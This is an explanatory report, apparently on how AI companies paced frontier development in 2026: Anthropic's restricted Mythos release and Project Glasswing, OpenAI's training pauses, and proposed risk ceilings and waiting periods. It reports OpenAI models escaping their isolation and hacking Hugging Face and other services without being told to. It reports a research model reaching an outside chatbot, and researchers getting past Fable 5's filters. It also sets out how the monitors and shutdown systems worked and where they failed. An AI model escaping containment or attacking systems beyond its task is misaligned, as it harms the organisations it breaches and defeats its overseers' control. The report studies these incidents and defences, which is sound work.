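Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

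The partners were to search their own products and open-source code for flaws, fix what they found, and share what they learned with each other. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Meanwhile it would develop filters against misuse and try them first on a new model in its weaker Opus line, where a failure would do less harm.

Iterative deployment relies on public use to reveal problems, whereas Anthropic wanted selected users to fix problems before the public had the model. As with GPT-2, the restriction applied only to people outside the company. Anthropic did not limit internal use until later.

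### General use nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Separate AI systems screened its conversations. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to distil the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity filters, was available only to Glasswing partners.

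Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. On 2 June, a week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general access. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test.

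Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could release the model sooner. Its product lead told Fortune that the filters might block some harmless requests at first, but that the company wanted to offer the model safely "as soon as we could" (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both versions. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic nevertheless added a filter that stopped the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases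 but caused more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic could add the filter after release because it had kept the weights private.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the gain

Two days after the June launch, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared each model's score with the linear trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws, so the index is a poor measure of how well it can find them.

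Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was two to three months ahead (interval 1 to 5). Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because several tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. On other benchmarks, both models scored so close to the maximum that the results hardly distinguished them.

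AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar difference between versions. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours and was the hardest AISI test that any model had completed at the time. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI said that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected one.

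The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge because Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for it on which models still had room to improve. Epoch AI instead used records of serious flaws in software from 21 notable organisations. The number recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Isolating the model's contribution would require giving old and new models equal budgets.

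Some evidence suggested that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, had used several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools, though those tools may have left little for it to find.

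Epoch AI concluded that the practical advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. That judgement was still far from reliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

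### Whether Mythos was a jump

Epoch AI's seven-month figure measures a departure from a trend over calendar time, so it doesn't show whether Mythos was a jump, which is a departure from the trend relative to inputs. As with METR's index, that depends on how much more compute Anthropic used for Mythos than for its previous models.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's larger size and the time that had passed. But he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models was itself effectively a break. Outsiders cannot check his calculation because Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture or training data even for Mythos 5, as *Behold Mythos!* notes.

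The gain was therefore abrupt in time, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it was abrupt relative to inputs. It also followed rapid progress: IAPS describes the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a notable jump when it came out in February. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox attributes Mythos's importance to a dangerous threshold effect, which fits the chess example, where steady improvement suddenly changes who wins.

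If size explains most of the gain, Anthropic could have made the step smaller by training a model of intermediate size first. A restricted release leaves the step the same size and only delays when the rest of the world encounters the new capability.

### What defenders fixed

In about six weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

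Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate of severity | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
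| Patched | 75 |

Finding flaws had become easier than checking and repairing them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies could patch their own code faster. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had already answered part of this complaint by explaining that the software industry normally keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that users can update first, and that most of that time had yet to pass.

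More time helped only a little. Garrity found that, after nearly five months, about 10% of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Both numbers are small, but they exclude fixes that partners made in their own products.

A patch does not protect people until they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October researchers showed that a model with public weights could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Defenders therefore need a head start long enough to distribute patches as well as write them. The nine weeks between the April announcement and Fable 5 are shorter than the 90 days that the industry allows for a single flaw.

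### How soon others caught up

Whether nine weeks was too short depends on how well Fable 5's filters work, because they were meant to keep the dangerous abilities restricted after June. It also depends on when other developers offer similar abilities without such filters.

One rival was close almost immediately. On 30 April, Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that, unlike Mythos, anyone could already use it. That comparison involved the earlier version of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 had safeguards of its own. By July, four publicly released models with private weights had completed AISI's simulated attack, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports. (CAISI is the US government's counterpart to AISI.)

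The length of the head start depends more on open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them or reliably filter what people ask them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that they lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but cautions that it can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the leaps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

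That summer, the Chinese model Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. In August, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test involving known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was still well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on another test, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

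The ability to work with known flaws spread within months, but the strongest exploit-building ability stayed with a few companies for longer. Mythos Preview had also clearly improved most at building exploits, so the restriction probably kept a valuable ability from attackers. Its direct benefit to defenders is less certain, because they might have found many of the same flaws with a public model and the same funding.

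Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. If other developers do the same, defenders will have more time than they would if only one company restricted its release.

### Who was left without access

Large American technology companies dominated the launch group. On 2 June, eight weeks after that group gained access, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. India, Japan, Germany and France were among the countries added, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

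Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the expansion brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

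A restricted release deliberately widens the gap between insiders and the public. Partners can secure their products with a tool that their smaller competitors cannot buy, and independent researchers cannot check the developer's claims. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who found it suspicious that Anthropic announced a powerful model but "you can't evaluate it yourself". Access can also depend on politics. After the export controls, US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its foreign partners.

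Anthropic responds that the gap is temporary and that releasing the model without protections would have been worse, since almost anyone could have attacked flawed software cheaply. People without access also benefit when a partner repairs software they use. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify.

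This is a good defence of withholding the exploit-building ability, but a weaker defence of letting a single company choose who is protected first. AISI's tests independently confirmed the model's abilities, which partly addresses the complaint about verification, but nobody has checked the flaw counts as thoroughly. Legislators and the public did at least learn from the April announcement what the model could do, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies for each level of access.

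## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 and conditions for going on

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after training it. In 2026, OpenAI acted at an earlier stage by pausing some of its training twice, first after its models broke into another company's systems and again after a research model reached the internet. It also drew up conditions that later training must meet. Under such rules, a company may go ahead once it has enough evidence of safety, however long that takes.

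### The incident involving Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls isolating them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. A staged or restricted release could not have prevented this, because it happened during testing inside the company.

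OpenAI already had a rule for when to stop development. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The framework is voluntary, although the European Union's AI Act requires frontier companies to have such a policy. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have reached the Critical level. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical, and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was.

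### The two-week pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, and then decided case by case which jobs could restart. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra.

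Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first so that it could restart before the rest.

Jobs that run untrusted code now need stronger isolation, and OpenAI designed its network controls so that one compromised service would not be enough to give a model internet access. The company previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (roughly a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

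OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. With the same hardware, the company can do about a sixth less of that work (1 − 1/1.2), so monitoring slows research slightly.

The hold on the largest run probably did more to keep progress gradual than the two-week pause. A pause delays the next step without making it smaller. During the hold, OpenAI trained and tested models at smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked, so its staff could learn from intermediate models before starting the largest run.

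### The September pause

On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in its containment and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

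OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It said work would resume once it had validated its repairs and finished further adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI planned to retrain the model that had reached the chatbot from scratch, with more work on alignment.

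The contact with the chatbot was minor compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but it was a useful test of the August measures. Detection worked quickly, but containment and the automatic shutdown failed. If OpenAI had required the shutdown to pass a test before resuming in August, it might have found the fault earlier.

The pause did not cover releases, and OpenAI introduced three new models while it lasted. But on 28 September the company delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful, but it may also lead the model to keep looking for a way around a restriction.

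### Reviews from research to release

Under its November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
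| Staff use | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' own tasks and systems | Alignment, automated filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models still in training have not finished their safety training or passed release reviews. Researchers also use them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Training also involves far too many actions for people to check one by one.

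Letting staff use a model raises the risk considerably because a misbehaving model can then affect OpenAI's own systems directly. The company therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past programming sessions to see how it tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. Monitoring is easier if a model that intends to cheat writes this down while reasoning.

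OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no working stop function. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models stops too. The system would have made a large difference in September, when the run lasted another two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule gives the order. In September, 18 minutes passed before the alert arrived and a person acknowledged it.

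In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's frontier models no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the new training environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also from OpenAI, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among their findings. It is much better for OpenAI's testers to find such holes than for a model in training to find them, but the findings also show how hard it is to establish that none are left.

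### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. OpenAI wants a similar argument before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This argument is harder to make because the finished model does not exist yet, so it has to cover whatever the model may become during the run.

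OpenAI published its first guidelines on 28 September, in the middle of the second pause. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out the procedure:

1. The team responsible for a run argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
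3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case.

The veto is a stronger check than the procedure in the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal group made recommendations that OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject. However, all the reviewers still work for the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organisations, including METR, assess the company's models and safeguards from inside.

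OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

### A ceiling on risk

The idea of making further development depend on safeguards is older than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic's 2023 policy was an early example. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a process in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and prepare to pause if those safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists conditions for halting development among the features such policies share. These policies mostly use a model's capabilities to decide when stronger safeguards are needed. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government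 limit the estimated risk itself.

The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them an employee's level of access to each company. The assessors would estimate how likely the company's work is to cause an existential catastrophe over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company whose average exceeded the ceiling would have to reduce its risk, by slowing down or in some other way. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe.

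The group's example is the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. It supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It thinks the ceiling could lower that chance to about 40% with the United States still ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it puts the average at about 1% a month.

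If every company runs the same monthly risk *r*, and the risks are independent, the total for *n* companies over *t* months is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* × *t*)

If three companies each run a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe for 17 months, the chance of avoiding one is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe. By the same formula, a total risk of 75% over 18 months comes to about 2.5% a month for each company, so the 1% ceiling would require them to cut their monthly risk by more than half.

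| Monthly risk per company | Total after 12 months | After 17 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 23% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 5% | 9% |

The 17 months are slightly shorter than the 18 that the group assumes at full speed, but pacing is supposed to lengthen the period. If pacing added a year to the 18 months, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach a total risk of 60%. Keeping the total at 40% over those 30 months would require a monthly ceiling of just under 0.6% per company. The total would be somewhat lower if the companies' risks were linked, for instance because they all used the same flawed method and would fail together.

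A company can also meet a monthly ceiling by spreading a dangerous step over more time. Suppose training and using a new model carries a total risk of 12%. Over three months this is about 4% a month, far above the ceiling, but over a year it is only about 1% a month. The delay helps if the company uses it to make the model safer, but otherwise the total risk is the same. A regulator could guard against this by also limiting the total risk for each new model.

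The AI Futures Project calls its ceiling "enormously high" and compares it with US Federal Aviation Administration rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and an AI accident could end in human extinction. The group chose such a high ceiling because it expects an unrestricted race to be even more dangerous and thinks Chinese competition limits how far the United States can slow down alone. It warns that even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so fast. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre.

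### The case for pacing by risk

Limiting risk rather than speed gives companies a reason to do anything that makes AI development safer, not just to slow down. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down is a crude response. The company should withdraw the model and find out what went wrong, and a risk limit gives it a reason to do so. A risk limit also gives companies a reason to adopt safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute. A cap on compute for capability research would not, because the less efficient algorithms would use up more of their allowance.

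A risk ceiling may also time the slowdown better. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that holding capability research to a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. A risk ceiling restricts companies most when models are most dangerous. More capable models can also do more safety research, so a month gained at that stage is worth more. But if companies can't protect their models from theft and distillation, it may be better to slow down earlier, when rivals have less to steal.

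### The difficulty of judging the risk

All this depends on assessors producing estimates that companies and the government can trust, but those estimates could vary widely. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.8% and 3%. The average is 1.4%, so the company breaks the rule even though two of the three estimates are below the ceiling. If the government used the median instead, the company would pass. The choice of assessors and the method of combining their estimates could therefore matter as much as the ceiling.

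The evidence also has to be very strong. Suppose assessors think a model has an 80% chance of having no harmful hidden aims, which is odds of 4 to 1. To become 99% confident, or 99 to 1, they need evidence that is about 25 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Good behaviour in tests may fall far short of that, since an unsafe model that recognises a test can behave well too. METR's existing reviews contain no numerical estimate of risk, and the AI Futures Project notes that its proposal would need one.

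Companies would have a strong incentive to persuade assessors that their models are safe. The group doubts that institutions can easily resist this pressure, and fears that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. A government could also use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, and it would be hard to prove that an assessor was biased. A limit on compute applies to every frontier company equally, and violations are easier to prove.

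Having several assessors and publishing their reasoning would reduce these problems but not remove them. Some conditions need much less judgement, because an inspector can test them directly. Examples are whether a halt order takes effect within 35 seconds and whether a training environment has a working internet connection. Meeting such conditions doesn't show that the total risk is below 1% a month, but a failure to meet them is harder to dispute. OpenAI's conditions combine such checks with a broader safety argument, for which the company has not set a numerical limit on risk.

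The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the ideal system, but in August it recommended simpler measures first, starting with a temporary pause. It has since rejected the approach for now in a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Amodei's proposal is still closer to conditional pacing, since it ties the pace to safeguards that outside evaluators have checked. The ceiling also does little for research that helps only later, because it rewards companies for keeping their risk low in the coming months.

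### How much the pauses delayed capability

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for that long, at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would be about 15% shorter on any given date than without the pauses.

The true effect could be smaller, because smaller training runs, other research and product work continued through the first pause. It could also be larger, because the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks, one model had to restart training, and monitoring still uses computing power. Release dates don't settle the question, since a model released in late September could have finished training before the pause began.

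The pauses were too short to create much of an overhang. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, or 12% in 25 days, so any catch-up growth from hardware would have been small compared with the usual step between models.

OpenAI also says that stopping puts it at a competitive disadvantage, since other developers could continue. Its leaders have proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They want the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but have not specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

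## Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

OpenAI paused its training in 2026 after its models broke out of their test environments. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a slowdown that no incident had prompted. For 14 days after it trains each new frontier model, the company will not use that model for capability research, so the model cannot help build its successor during that time. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest.

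### What Anthropic announced

Amodei described the measures in the second of his essays on pacing, alongside proposals for a federal law. The 14-day waiting period applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and alignment research during that time if it considers the model safe for internal use. The company calls the period an experiment and may lengthen it. For the federal law, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

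Anthropic wants to use the delay to better protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

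More than 100 technical employees at Anthropic are moving from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of people from those teams had already moved to safety work in recent months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that several of the company's most senior capability researchers are among those moving. Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited the internal use of one model until it had done more tests.

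As part of its safety work, Anthropic is cleaning up its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. It has also started to assess major algorithmic changes for alignment and monitorability before it trains models with them, according to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Monitorability is how easily an overseer can tell what a model is doing, for example by reading its reasoning.

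### How a waiting period slows the loop

Suppose a company has just trained model A, and its researchers would work *s* times as fast with A as with the previous model.

1. Without a waiting period, they start using A at once to develop its successor, model B.
2. With a waiting period of *L* days, they carry on with the previous model at the old speed.
3. After *L* days they switch to A and finish the remaining work at the new speed.

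Research doesn't stop during the wait, so B arrives less than *L* days late:

delay = *L* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If A doubles the speed of research, 14 days of work at the old speed achieve as much as seven days with A, so the company loses seven days. The table gives the delay to B in other cases, assuming developing B takes longer than the waiting period.

| Speedup from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
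|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5-fold | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2-fold | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10-fold | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

How large *s* is depends on how much AI labour contributes to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

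Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If model A multiplies total labour by ten while compute stays the same, research goes about 3.5 times as fast, and a 14-day wait sets it back ten days. If humans still do 95% of the work and A doubles the AI's contribution, total labour rises by 5%, research speeds up by less than 3%, and the same wait sets it back about nine hours. The delay is also small if experiments are the bottleneck, because extra labour then hardly speeds up research, however much of it AI supplies.

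The waiting period therefore slows a company only a little while AI labour matters little, and more as the loop gets stronger. It also limits how fast generations can follow one another. If each generation has to wait before it can help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 such generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The rule does not limit how much one generation can improve on the last, so a company that found a much better method could still make a large jump in capability.

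### What the rule has to define

Companies update their models frequently, so a waiting period needs a clear starting point. If the period starts when the main training run ends, a company could be using a substantially improved version two weeks later. California's SB 27 would start the period when the developer last changed the model's weights, as *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains.

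Another option is to limit capability instead of age. elifland and romeo mention letting a company use a newer model for research if it is no more capable than the models the company had when the waiting period began. The company could then replace an old model with a cheaper one of equal ability, but someone would have to judge whether the two were equal.

They also distinguish waiting periods that apply only inside the company from "uniform" ones that also cover customers. Under an internal-only rule, a developer could sell a new model on the day it finished training, and a rival that bought access could use it for capability research two weeks before the developer could. The developer could prevent this by releasing the model later, but that would widen the gap between what it has and what the public has.

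Outsiders would need to check how a company uses each model. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log what every job on their chips does and which model it runs, and suggest auditors could use the same logs to verify a waiting period. It would be harder to tell whether a particular job was capability research. For example, a researcher might ask the new model to help make training more stable, which could make the next model both safer and more capable.

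### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these waiting periods would delay two milestones. One is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is as good at AI research as the best humans and so can fully automate it. The other is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

Lifland reports that if Anthropic's 14-day period applied throughout the takeoff, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

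In both cases the delay to the first milestone is similar to the waiting period, and the delay to the second is nearly twice as long. This is plausibly because each further generation between full automation of AI research and the second milestone also has to wait, so the waits add up. Anthropic's rule would probably have less effect than in the model, because it covers only AI models that advance the frontier. A company acting alone also can't delay when a rival reaches a milestone.

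Lifland considers even 60 to 90 days only a good first step, and the group suggests nine months. If the delays kept growing in proportion, a nine-month wait would postpone full automation of AI research by six to nine months and the second milestone by about 15 months. These estimates may be misleading because several generations of models could appear within nine months. A company's newest model would then be far more capable than the one its researchers were allowed to use, which would increase both the delay and the temptation to cheat. For comparison, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on research compute would gain about a year.

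A compute cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, when AI does more of the research. elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if that were politically possible.

### Why six weeks of delay may gain only a few days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The two assessments are compatible because Amodei is talking about competition. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he points out that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to 12 months.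 Six weeks can be a large part of such a lead but have little effect on when someone builds a dangerous model.

The modelled effect of delaying the training run is small because research continues. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff can look for better algorithms, improve existing models with reinforcement learning and plan the next run in more detail. If the company also uses the chips it had set aside for pretraining to run experiments, some of that work will go faster. The 14-day waiting period is shorter but has a larger modelled effect because it applies to every new frontier model and restricts the research itself.

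The delay could even make the next step in capability slightly larger. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, and a run that starts in January can use that increase. This is a small version of the overhang problem, and Anthropic could avoid it by keeping the run at the size planned for November and not adding the newest methods.

The delay gives Anthropic time for particular safety tasks. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is using Claude to write software that replaces some third-party products. Better security also helps with pacing, because a thief who copied a new model's weights would not be bound by any waiting period. However, the number of issues fixed is weak evidence of how many serious ones remain, and Amodei has not published a test that the company must pass before pretraining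 can begin.

Moving more than 100 people could slow capability research for longer than the delay does. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that lost a tenth of its research labour but kept its compute would work about 6% more slowly for as long as the people were away. Losing experienced researchers may slow the work more than the formula predicts, because humans at Anthropic still choose most of what to work on. The people moved will also speed up safety research, which a waiting period does not do directly.

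### How much AI speeds up research

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration, but Tadepalli puts the share below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Some of the acceleration that appears to come from AI is then due to the extra compute.

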